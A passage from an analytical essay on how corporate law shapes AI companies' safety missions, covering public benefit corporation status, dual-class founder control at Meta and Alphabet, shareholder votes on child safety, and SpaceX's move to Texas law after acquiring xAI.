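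A court might have struck down craigslist's poison pill even if the company had been a PBC. Newmark and Buckmaster could then have defended community service as a purpose in its own right, which would have answered Chandler's main legal objection. But Chandler also found that they acted out of resentment and that the pill had no reasonable connection to the culture they wanted to preserve. The PBC statute protects informed and disinterested decisions, so a board that uses the mission as a pretext for a private quarrel could still lose.

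A pretext is harder to expose when directors are not in a dispute with anyone and simply prefer to release a product. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could cite that purpose to delay a dangerous model, or to release it before a less careful rival released its own. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also described an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley, where people really believe their work is good for humanity. Directors who share that belief can misuse their discretion without being dishonest.

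Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest whatever their legal form. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have tried more unusual structures, but all three need enormous amounts of capital. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of PBC status, because there are so few companies and they differ in so many other ways. Still, the argument about capital is persuasive, because PBC status allows directors to disappoint investors but does not provide another source of money.

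Investors may think that public benefit corporation status has real effects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that it could lead some to discount Anthropic's stock. A discount would mean that they expected the status to cost them money, though they might be worried about poor management rather than stricter safety.

Directors who already want to protect safety can cite their legal permission to balance profit against the mission when shareholders object, but directors who want to release a risky model can also cite it when accused of neglecting the mission. The permission does not change who elects directors, so under ordinary voting rules investors can still elect ones who will strike a different balance.

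Founders can bind directors more tightly. Section 365(c) lets a charter treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. The charter could also require public reports that measure the company against an outside standard. Laster describes a firmer device, a limited purpose clause that denies the company the power to do certain things. Even an ordinary corporation can use one. Such a clause might prohibit the release of any model that failed a named independent test, and a shareholder could ask a court to declare a prohibited release void. The $2 million threshold would apparently not apply, because section 367 covers only suits about the balance.

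A charter clause that defined the mission by a specific test would be rigid, because the test might become useless within a year or two and the company would need a charter amendment to replace it. The charter could instead let an independent panel update the test, but someone would have to choose the panel. Founders who reject both options may have good reasons, but they leave the meaning of the mission to the directors, and so to whoever has the votes to elect them.

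## Dual-class stock and the record of founder control

Founders who want those votes for themselves usually rely on dual-class stock, which gives some classes of shares more votes than others. The public typically buys shares with one vote each, while the founders keep shares with ten. Few dual-class companies have had a safety mission, but economists have studied them for decades, so they offer the best evidence on how the effects of founder control change over time.

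### How a tenth of the shares can carry half the votes

Let *x* be the fraction of all the shares that the founder holds. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founder's fraction of the votes is

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. A founder with 20 percent of the shares has 71 percent of the votes.

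If each founder share carries *k* votes and every other share carries one, a founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares for a majority of the votes. Some recent listings went beyond ten to one, according to Renaissance Capital, which researches companies going public. A founder needs about 6.3 percent of the shares at the crypto company BitGo's ratio of 15 to 1, and about 3.2 percent at the software company Navan's ratio of 30 to 1.

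Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs for control, because a company can sell them without giving the public any more votes. If half of the public's shares carry no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs about 4.8 percent of the company's shares to hold a majority of the votes.

Facebook, now Meta, tried to use non-voting shares in this way. In April 2016 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, used his majority of the votes to approve a plan that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4 percent of the company. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, while shareholders were suing over it, according to *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2019). Bebchuk had served as an expert in the lawsuit. Bebchuk and Kastiel also calculated that the two founders of Snap, who each owned about 18 percent when it listed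 in 2017, could sell down to 1.4 percent each without losing control, which Snap did not disclose in its offering documents.

### Why the gap between votes and ownership matters

Bebchuk and Kastiel use the term "small-minority controller" for a founder who controls a company while owning less than 15 percent of its equity. In their comparison, such a founder lacks two reasons to be careful with other people's money, the threat of removal and a large share of any loss. The chief executive of a company with scattered shareholders may own very little of it, but has to worry about dismissal or a takeover. An owner with 60 percent of the equity cannot be dismissed, but bears most of the loss from any mistake.

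A founder who owns a fraction *s* of a company bears only that fraction of any loss, so the founder would accept a loss to the company of up to *B*/*s* in exchange for a private benefit *B*. For a private benefit of $100 million, that limit is $200 million if the founder owns half the company, $1 billion at 10 percent and $2.5 billion at 4 percent. Because the acceptable loss doubles each time the stake halves, Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the costs of founder control to rise steeply as the stake shrinks. They think the problem could affect a founder's choice of strategy, deals with the founder's other businesses, responses to takeover offers and whether the founder stays on as chief executive.

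A founder who owns 4 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion has $60 billion at stake, which is good reason to want the share price to rise. That may be enough to encourage hard work, but it does not remove the temptation to spend the company's money on personal goals. With such a small stake, the founder bears little of the cost, whether the money goes to a safety measure or to racing a rival.

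Most of these founders could still sell more of their shares without losing control. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of dual-class companies and found that a substantial majority of the companies would let the controller keep control with less than 10 percent of the equity. A sizable fraction would allow it with less than 5 percent. Investors who bought shares because the founder had a large stake may have no way to make the founder keep it.

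### How common the structure has become

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard count of US companies going public. According to his *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), about 10 percent of the companies that went public from 1980 to 2025 had dual-class stock. In 2025 the share was 41 percent (37 of 90 companies), the highest of any year in the series. Of the 31 technology companies that went public that year, 15 had dual-class stock.

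*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) applies different filters and puts the 2025 share lower, at about 35 percent. It also reports that dual-class companies accounted for close to 95 percent of the market value of newly listed technology companies from 2020 through 2022, and again in 2025. Investors who want to own the largest new technology companies can hardly avoid dual-class stock.

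Venture capital funds have also become more willing to accept dual-class stock. Daines and Klausner had found it less common at venture-backed companies, and in Adams and Ferreira's data only 4.1 percent of the venture-backed companies that listed from 2000 to 2012 had it. From 2013 to 2025, 38.8 percent of venture-backed technology companies used it, slightly more than the 36.4 percent of other technology companies. The funds negotiate with founders and understand the terms. They may accept founder control because they trust the founders, or because they would otherwise lose the best deals to competitors.

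### How dual-class companies have performed

Ritter also compared the shares' average returns over the three years after their first day of trading, for companies that listed from 1980 to 2024. The last column shows those returns minus the returns of established companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies | Number | Three-year return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
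|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Dual-class companies did better in both groups, though outside technology the advantage over similar companies almost disappears. The technology comparison is partly between companies from different eras. Almost half of the dual-class technology companies listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7 percent of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class ones listed in 1999 or 2000, just before or during the collapse of the dot-com bubble. Adjusting for the market removes some of the effect of these different listing dates, but probably not all of it. Founders with unusually promising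 companies may also be better able to insist on keeping control, in which case the structure would not have caused the returns.

Ritter's figures also stop after three years, before problems with founder control have had much time to develop. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) covers US companies from 1980 to 2019. At listing, dual-class companies had higher average valuations than single-class ones, perhaps because of their founders' vision and skill. The premium tended to fade as the companies aged, possibly because the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened. In a 2018 version of the study, the premium disappeared after about six years, according to the University of Notre Dame, where Cremers teaches (Roddel, 2018).

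*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied the gap between insiders' votes and their claim on profits. In an ordinary company, a founder who buys more shares gains both together, so their effects on the company's value are hard to tell apart. Dual-class stock separates them. Using data from 1995 to 2002, Gompers and colleagues found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits and less when insiders had more votes. Companies with particular problems may be more likely to choose dual-class stock, so they also made estimates using characteristics that predict the choice but should not affect value directly. These estimates pointed the same way but were statistically weaker.

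In *Sticking Around Too Long?*, Kim and Michaely found that as dual-class companies matured, their valuations fell and they became less efficient than single-class companies, with weaker profit margins, innovation and labour productivity. The extra price that investors paid for shares with more votes rose as companies aged, which suggests that control was becoming more valuable to the people who had it.

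The decline with age may partly reflect which companies stay in the data. A badly run single-class company is easier to take over, so it may drop out while a badly run dual-class company remains. The older single-class companies would then look better because the worst ones were gone. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the research in 2008 and again in 2026, and both times judged the evidence on value inconclusive.

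These studies measure returns, firm value and efficiency, not safety. A company can do well on all three while harming people who have no stake in it, as DuPont did for decades. A fading premium gives shareholders a reason to want founder control to end, but the public can't tell from it whether founders have become less careful.

### The case for a time limit

Bebchuk and Kastiel made the main argument against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted, for the sake of argument, that a talented founder might be worth protecting when a company goes public. But they said the founder's advantage tends to shrink as the business and its market change, while the costs of founder control tend to grow, and the founder can't be relied on to notice this and give up control.

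A founder may refuse to give up control even when equal votes would make the company more valuable. If equal votes would raise the value of a $100 billion company by 10 percent, shareholders would gain $10 billion. A founder with 5 percent of the shares would receive $500 million of this but lose all the benefits of control. The founder will refuse if those benefits are worth more than $500 million to the founder. As the founder sells shares, the founder's part of the gain shrinks, so refusing means giving up less money.

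Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favour sunsets that take effect without the founder's consent. In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require time-based sunsets at newly listed dual-class companies. The Council recommends a limit of seven years, and the fund manager BlackRock also supported time limits. Neither exchange has adopted the requirement. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to list on Nasdaq described a controlling founders' share that would end when too few of its seven co-founders remained, rather than on a fixed date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

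Defenders reply that seven years is arbitrary. Even if the average premium lasts about six years, some founders become a burden after two and others are still the best choice after twenty. Adams and Ferreira also warn that founders who cannot keep control may raise less money from the public. An AI company could therefore stay private longer, with less disclosure and, if it is a public benefit corporation, a much higher threshold for lawsuits over its mission.

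Kim and Michaely found that most of the sunset provisions companies had adopted were ineffective. They suggest limiting dual-class structures by the company's age, or holding a regular vote in which shareholders with weaker voting rights could end the structure. The vote would let a successful founder stay in control, which answers part of the objection to a fixed date. But investors could also use it to end the control of a founder whose safety spending had cost them money.

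The evidence is mixed on whether founders stay chief executive longer at dual-class companies. In Adams and Ferreira's data, founders who were chief executive when their company listed and later left the post did so after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at single-class ones. But among companies still listed after seven years, 75 percent of founder-chief executives remained in post at those with dual-class stock, compared with 67 percent at the others. Neither comparison measures control very well, because a founder can leave the job and keep their voting power.

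Adams and Ferreira also describe a theory in which dual-class stock makes founders easier to replace. Suppose a founder owns half of a company with one vote per share, and a more capable buyer wants control. The buyer has to purchase a large block of shares from someone who knows more about their value, and the two may never agree on a price. With ten-vote shares, control requires a much smaller block, so they have less money to disagree about and a sale is more likely. Many charters prevent this by turning high-vote shares into ordinary ones when the founder sells them. Where a charter allows such a sale, it could be bad for a safety mission, since buying out the founder who believed in a safety policy would be the cheapest way to end it.

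Ending unequal votes does not necessarily give shareholders full control, either. *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* found that companies that merged their share classes made their boards more independent but also adopted more takeover defences. A founder who loses extra votes may still have a friendly board that is hard to replace.

### Meta: what outside shareholders asked for

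Meta has the longest record of any leading AI developer controlled by a single founder. It went public in 2012 and now says it wants to build "personal superintelligence". Zuckerberg controls about 342 million of its 2.54 billion shares (13.5 percent) but 60.8 percent of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His share of the votes matches the formula almost exactly because he holds nearly all the ten-vote shares. If the shares he sold became one-vote shares, he could sell nearly a third of his holding and keep a majority of the votes.

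Meta's shareholders have pressed the company about harm to children since 2019. Their proposals are requests, so the board could ignore one even if it passed, but a majority vote is embarrassing and directors often respond to it. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposes cannot get a majority.

As You Sow's *Shareholders Warned Meta's Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026), a press release from a shareholder advocacy group, describes a proposal that shareholders voted on in 2022. The proposal asked for a report on why Meta had failed to control hate speech, disinformation and content that encouraged violence or endangered people's health and safety. By the group's count, 63.1 percent of independent shareholders supported it, but the official result was 19 percent. In 2023 a proposal specifically on child safety won 53.8 percent of the votes that management did not control, according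 to IPJC (2026), an investor coalition. Proxy Impact, which has organised many of these proposals, says the highest result for a child safety proposal by the same measure is 59 percent.

These counts come from campaigners, but anyone can repeat the method with official figures. The board opposed every shareholder proposal in May 2026, so Zuckerberg presumably cast all his votes against them. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, subtracted those votes from the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

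| Proposal in May 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executives' pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of shares | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess the data-protection risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

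Zuckerberg's votes defeated requests for more caution in 2022 and 2023. In 2026, outside shareholders would have rejected the safety and AI proposals even without his votes. The proposals differed, and an investor may want better reporting on child safety but not changes to executive pay. Large fund managers have also become less willing to support social proposals. Still, the results do not show that outside shareholders consistently wanted more caution and only Zuckerberg resisted.

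In 2026, Meta's outside shareholders supported the proposals that would have made Mark Zuckerberg more accountable to them. They still wanted him on the board, and cast about 79 percent of their votes for his re-election as a director. They cast only 44.6 percent for another director, John Elkann, who would have fallen short of a majority without Zuckerberg's votes.

The votes of 2022 and 2023 are evidence against the claim that investors are always the main threat to safety. At Meta, most outside investors were sometimes more cautious than the founder who could overrule them. But their votes are limited evidence, because supporting a report costs an investor almost no money. Nobody asked them to approve a change that would clearly have reduced the time teenagers spent on Instagram and the resulting advertising revenue.

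Investors have objected more strongly to Meta's spending on AI. In April 2026 the company raised its forecast for the year's capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and its shares fell 10 percent. Kwok (2026) attributed the fall to fast-growing spending with a slow and uncertain payoff. Investors were pressing Meta to slow down because they were worried about their money, not about dangerous models, and Zuckerberg could ignore them. An expensive safety programme might get the same reaction, since its payoff would also be slow and hard to see.

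### The settlement of August 2026

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use among young people. Up to $16.7 billion of this would resolve a federal case then on trial in Oakland, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), which counts only the states' agreement, reported that Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopted comparable protections. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American.

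The agreement would also limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Meta's products by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor would monitor compliance. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

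As You Sow argues that Meta could have avoided this cost by listening to its shareholders. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, because most of the proposals were for reports, which Meta might have published while changing little. As You Sow withdrew an earlier proposal after Meta promised reforms, but the group says Meta never meaningfully carried them out.

More caution might not have made Meta more profitable. The maximum settlement payment is less than a quarter of Meta's 2025 operating income of $83 billion, and the company has ten years to pay most of it. Shareholders may have gained more from teenagers' attention than they will lose in the settlement. If so, investors who cared only about money were right to tolerate the risk, and those who voted for more caution either cared about the children or expected a larger penalty.

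Because Zuckerberg owns only 13.5 percent of Meta, he also bears only about $2.4 billion of an $18 billion payment. The other shareholders bear the remaining $15.6 billion, although they had no power to change the policy. They can still sue over failures of oversight. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over the company's handling of user data.

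A seven-year sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's special votes in 2019, the year shareholders began pressing Meta on child safety. Outside investors could then have replaced directors who ignored them, but judging by their votes in 2026, they might not have used that power to protect children. The states obtained limits that would apply no matter who controlled the company.

### Alphabet: founders who left the job but kept the votes

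Google went public in 2004 with ten-vote shares for its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and later added a class of shares with no votes. Its parent company, Alphabet, can issue these non-voting shares to employees and investors without weakening the founders' control. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept a majority of the votes. A study of chief executive tenure would count this as a departure, even though they could still choose every director.

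Founder-controlled companies such as Alphabet and Meta have little reason to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, because their founders decide the result. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in each of the past two years, while Amazon, which has no controlling founder, tried to exclude twelve in 2025 and seven in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

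Page and Brin had a majority of Alphabet's votes in 2021, when Google refused to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, so outside shareholders could not have forced that refusal by voting. DeepMind's founders wanted protection from a commercial owner whose own founders had final control over it.

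## SpaceX, xAI and the move from Delaware to Texas law

Elon Musk has a larger share of the votes at SpaceX than Zuckerberg has at Meta, and under Texas law SpaceX's other shareholders have fewer ways to sue him. SpaceX owns xAI, so its move from Delaware shows what the founder of an AI company can gain by choosing among states, and how those states respond.

### From a pay ruling to a Texas listing

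On January 30, 2024, Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion that Tesla had granted Musk in 2018. Musk owned only about 22 percent of Tesla, but McCormick found that he had controlled the deal through his influence over the directors. Tesla's shareholders had approved the package without knowing how close the company's negotiators were to Musk, so Tesla still had to prove that the pay was fair, and it failed to do so.

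Musk publicly told companies never to incorporate in Delaware. On February 14, two weeks after the ruling, SpaceX converted from a Delaware corporation into a Texas one, according to its *Restated Certificate of Formation*. Musk had most of SpaceX's votes, so the other shareholders could not have stopped the move.

In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay package, ruling that cancelling all of it was the wrong remedy because it left him unpaid for six years of work. Musk eventually won under the legal system he had told others to avoid, although nobody could have counted on that in early 2024.

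Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in May 2025, fifteen months after SpaceX reincorporated there. *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) lists the law's main provisions, including legal presumptions in favour of directors and officers, narrower rights to inspect company records, waivers of jury trial and a minimum shareholding for derivative suits. To win damages from a director of a listed Texas company, a shareholder now has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. This is close to the Nevada standard that Barzuza criticised.

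SpaceX cannot have moved to get these rules, because they did not exist when it moved. Texas also has a weaker financial motive than Delaware, because its franchise tax depends on the business a company does in the state. Legislators may instead have wanted legal work, head offices or prestige. Texas law still changed in the direction the capture argument predicts, but the argument's first premise is that states earn money from incorporations, which explains Delaware's conduct better than Texas's.

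SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both companies, and xAI had already given up its benefit corporation status. In June, SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares to the public at $135 each. The sale raised $75 billion, then a US record, and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026).

### How Delaware changed its own law

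Delaware rewrote two parts of its law while companies were leaving the state or considering doing so. The first change followed a February 2024 ruling on an agreement signed by the board of the investment bank Moelis & Company. The agreement required the board to get approval from the bank's founder, Ken Moelis, before a long list of decisions. Laster, the judge who later dismissed the case against Zuckerberg, held that restrictions this broad belonged in the charter. Within months, legislators added section 122(18) to the corporation law, which lets a board sign such an agreement with a shareholder, without a shareholder vote, as long as the charter could lawfully have contained the same terms.

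The second change was Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025. A year earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had confirmed that courts would defer to a controller's deal only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders approved it. Under Senate Bill 21, approval from either one is enough for most deals. Someone with less than a third of the votes also cannot be a controller under the law without the right to elect most of the board, so Musk's 22 percent of Tesla would not have been enough.

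Both changes have survived in court. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late, which left the question about a board's powers to the new statute. In February it upheld Senate Bill 21, including its application to deals companies made before the law passed.

Defenders can fairly say that these changes fixed problems in the law. Lawyers had written agreements like Moelis's for years, especially for companies backed by venture capital, and the ruling cast doubt on whether many of those agreements were valid. Large shareholders without a majority also struggled to predict whether a court would treat them as controllers.

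But legislators could have removed the same uncertainty in ways that favoured outside shareholders. They could have required founders' vetoes to go into the charter, where shareholders vote on amendments, and defined a controller clearly while still requiring both approvals. Each time they chose the version controllers would prefer. Senate Bill 21 took less than six weeks to pass, and Delaware's secretary of state later credited it with easing companies' concerns about the state. The law did need repair, and the threat of departures probably influenced how Delaware repaired it.

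Section 122(18) could also help protect a safety mission. An AI company's board could sell a share to an independent safety trust and agree not to release certain models without the trust's consent. Later directors would have to honour that agreement or face a lawsuit. But a founder could use the section just as easily to obtain a veto over the same decisions.

### What SpaceX's shareholders agreed to

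The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk and a few others hold Class B shares, which carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed days before the sale, describes several other terms that make his control harder to end.

Class B holders vote separately to elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five seats on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk holds about 93 percent of the class, so he can choose most of the board even if his share of the overall vote falls below half.

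Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, boards at other dual-class companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder could then replace the directors. If SpaceX's directors thought Musk was about to release a dangerous model, they could vote against the release but could not fire him.

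The ten-vote Class B shares have no time-based sunset. Each becomes an ordinary share when its holder sells it to an outsider, so Musk's voting power would fall as he sold. His power to choose the board would last much longer because it depends on controlling Class B. Other people hold roughly 400 to 500 million Class B shares, and Musk needs only slightly more than that to control the class. If they sold nothing, he could sell down to between 3 and 4 percent of the company, with about a fifth of the overall vote, and still elect most of its directors.

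Musk can also vote shares he has not yet earned. In January 2026, SpaceX granted him a billion shares that depend on the company's market value and on a Mars colony of one million people. About 300 million more, which replaced an xAI award, depend on market value and on huge data centers in space, according to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (2026). Chatman notes that Musk cannot vote comparable shares at Tesla until he meets the targets.

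SpaceX's bylaws first direct shareholder claims to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court that began hearing cases in 2024. If the courts will not let SpaceX move a claim there, it goes to arbitration, a private process in which the parties present their case to paid arbitrators. Most press coverage made these terms sound simpler. Tully (2026), for example, reported in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* that all shareholder claims must go to arbitration.

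Law professor Mohsen Manesh explains the purpose of this route in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). A federal statute lets only federal courts hear most claims that a company misled people who traded its shares. SpaceX argues that the Texas court can hear those claims anyway, though it admits this is untested. If the argument fails, the claims go to arbitration, where federal law strongly supports bans on class actions.

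SpaceX's bylaws provide for court review of arbitration decisions much like an ordinary appeal, though a class-action lawyer quoted by Tully complains that arbitration removes appeals. The ban on class actions matters more. If a misleading statement cost each of 100,000 shareholders $5,000, together they would have a $500 million claim and could share one set of lawyers, but few of them would spend tens of thousands of dollars to recover $5,000 alone. SpaceX itself warns that the added costs of bringing a small claim could exceed what the shareholder might recover.

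Shareholders must hold 3 percent of the company's shares to bring a derivative suit, the highest threshold that Texas allows. That is about $53 billion of stock at the offering price. Tully thought that probably only Musk would own enough, but the prospectus shows one other holder above the threshold, a group of investment funds linked to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. Anyone else with 3 percent of the company in Class A shares would have owned more than 5 percent of that class and should have appeared in the same list. Smaller investors may combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

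If SpaceX's directors knowingly let xAI break a state safety law, they would breach their duties under Texas law as well as Delaware law. In Delaware, someone who owned a few shares at the time could try to sue them on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, the only individual holders known to qualify would be the founder and a fellow director's funds. Public authorities could still act against the company.

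Shareholders also face a new barrier to putting a proposal to a vote. They must have held enough stock for six months and must solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than a fifth of the votes combined, so the sponsors of a proposal criticising Musk would have to ask for his support to get it on the ballot. The prospectus is inconsistent about how much stock they need. One passage sets the minimum at 3 percent, while another says the bylaws adopt the requirements of the Texas statute, which also accepts $1 million of stock, a threshold many funds could meet.

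### Reconciling the figures for Musk's votes

Published estimates of Musk's voting power range from 79 to 88.4 percent. The lowest comes from reports of earlier filings, such as The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). The highest appears in the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board. The estimates differ mostly because they include different shares.

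| Musk's share of the votes | Where it appears | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | The Next Web, with 42% of the equity | Close to his holding without the 1.3 billion unearned shares |
| 85.1% | SpaceX, before the offering | Includes the unearned shares and 350 million more that he had options to buy |
| 84.4% | SpaceX, after the offering | The same holding, diluted by the new shares |
| 82.4% | SpaceX, on the prospectus cover | Includes the unearned shares but not the option shares, with a slightly different share count |
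| 88.4% | Council of Institutional Investors | Probably an error for 84.4% |

The Council's figure cannot be right, because selling new one-vote shares to the public reduces Musk's percentage. The best estimate is that he could cast 82.4 percent of the votes just after the listing, with about 46 percent of the shares. The final number may differ slightly because the charter SpaceX later filed authorises fewer Class B shares than the outstanding total projected in the prospectus. The unearned shares add only a few percentage points to his vote. Musk would control SpaceX today without them, but they would help him keep a majority if he sold stock or the company issued more.

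### What Musk needed Texas for

Delaware would have allowed most of the terms that give Musk control, so Texas law mattered more for the terms that limit what other shareholders can do about his control.

| SpaceX's terms | Would Delaware allow them? |
|---|---|
| Ten-vote shares with no time-based sunset | Yes |
| A class of shares that elects most directors | Yes |
| Removal of Musk only by Class B holders | Yes as a director, and probably as chief executive if the charter says so |
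| Freedom for Musk to pursue business opportunities elsewhere | Yes, for opportunities the company specifies |
| No separate vote for Class A holders on changes that harm their class | No, if the change affects the class's special rights |
| A 3 percent threshold for derivative suits | No |
| Arbitration of shareholder claims, with no class actions | No, according to Manesh |

The separate class vote has attracted less attention than arbitration but may matter as much. Delaware requires that vote, while Texas lets companies opt out, and SpaceX's charter removes nearly all such votes. SpaceX tells investors that they give up votes on matters including the exchange, reclassification or cancellation of their shares. Class B holders can still veto changes to their own rights. Musk still owes duties to the company and could be sued over an abusive amendment, but other shareholders could not vote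 it down.

Some of the differences from Delaware are smaller than they look. SpaceX's shareholders give up jury trials, for example, but Delaware's Court of Chancery has never used juries in these cases. Musk's critics also sued in Delaware over his Tesla pay and won, but the state's highest court later restored it.

The pattern fits Kahan's prediction that large shareholders who run their own companies will seek laws that make them hard to sue. Musk did not need Texas law to win votes, but without Senate Bill 29, one small shareholder could have challenged his next deal between SpaceX and another of his companies.

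SpaceX and Tesla may merge. Musk has called a merger a "good idea", and both boards have formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Texas lets a company ask a court at the start whether the members of such a committee are independent, and anyone who disputes the answer later needs new facts. An early ruling could reveal a committee's conflicts before it approves a bad deal, but it could also protect a committee whose conflicts come to light slowly. A SpaceX shareholder who thought the company had overpaid for Tesla would still need 3 percent of the stock to bring a derivative suit.

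### Investors' objections and the argument from consent

Large pension funds objected to SpaceX's terms before the sale. In a May 13 letter, the California Public Employees' Retirement System and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City described the terms as "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale, Tully reported. They objected to the permanent ten-vote shares, the limits on removing and suing Musk, and his holding three senior jobs at SpaceX while leading other large companies.

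The Council of Institutional Investors and several public funds followed on June 9, asking for equal votes or, failing that, a seven-year sunset, and for a board with at least two-thirds independent directors. SpaceX is a controlled company, meaning that one holder elects most of its directors, which exempts it from some independence rules for listed companies. It does not need even a majority of independent directors. The Council also asked SpaceX to let shareholders sue as a class and to reconsider a charter term that allows Musk and his affiliates to compete with the company.

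SpaceX priced its shares two days later and kept the two-class structure. The funds had objected on the grounds of the value and security of their investments. They had asked for nothing on AI safety, though independent directors and easier lawsuits might have helped with safety too.

Chatman gives the best defence of allowing the sale. US securities law generally requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors to decide whether to accept them. The prospectus described Musk's powers at length, and investors who disliked them could invest elsewhere. In her view, the listing tested "the right of investors to knowingly make a bad bargain". She presents Texas as committed to enforcing disclosed terms, while Delaware courts may still strike down conduct that is lawful but inequitable.

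The informed consent argument is strong for someone who reads the prospectus and chooses the shares, but weaker for an index fund, which buys the companies on a published list in set proportions. If SpaceX joins a major index, funds that track it will have to own the stock even if their managers object to the charter. The savers behind those funds may never have heard of Class B. Chatman acknowledges that such consent can be "a structural consequence of market design". Index providers could keep SpaceX out, but their customers want funds that reflect the whole market.

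Whether shareholders consented also depends on when they invested. People who bought shares in June 2026 knew about the Texas rules, but those who invested while SpaceX was a Delaware company did not agree to a 3 percent threshold and could not have blocked the move that later made it possible. Many of these earlier investors have made a lot of money, but that doesn't make the change any more voluntary. The people whom SpaceX's AI might harm had no say in the move or the threshold.

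If Winter's argument is right, Musk would at least have paid for the terms through a lower share price. The pressure was probably slight, because SpaceX sold only about 4 percent of the company. If the terms made the shares worth 5 percent less to outsiders, the company would have raised about $4 billion less. Musk's 46 percent of that loss would be less than $2 billion, a small price for permanent control of a company worth $1.77 trillion. There may also have been no discount at all.

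Courts have not settled whether all the terms are valid, and no ruling on SpaceX's own provisions is known. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, published after the listing, calls the dispute system "novel and untested" and reports that lawyers expect a challenge and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. In SpaceX's favor, a federal court upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company. Manesh thinks the class-action ban is most vulnerable when shareholders sue over the offering itself, because those claims would stay in the Texas court, without the federal protection that arbitration clauses have.

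### Whether anything protects the mission from Musk

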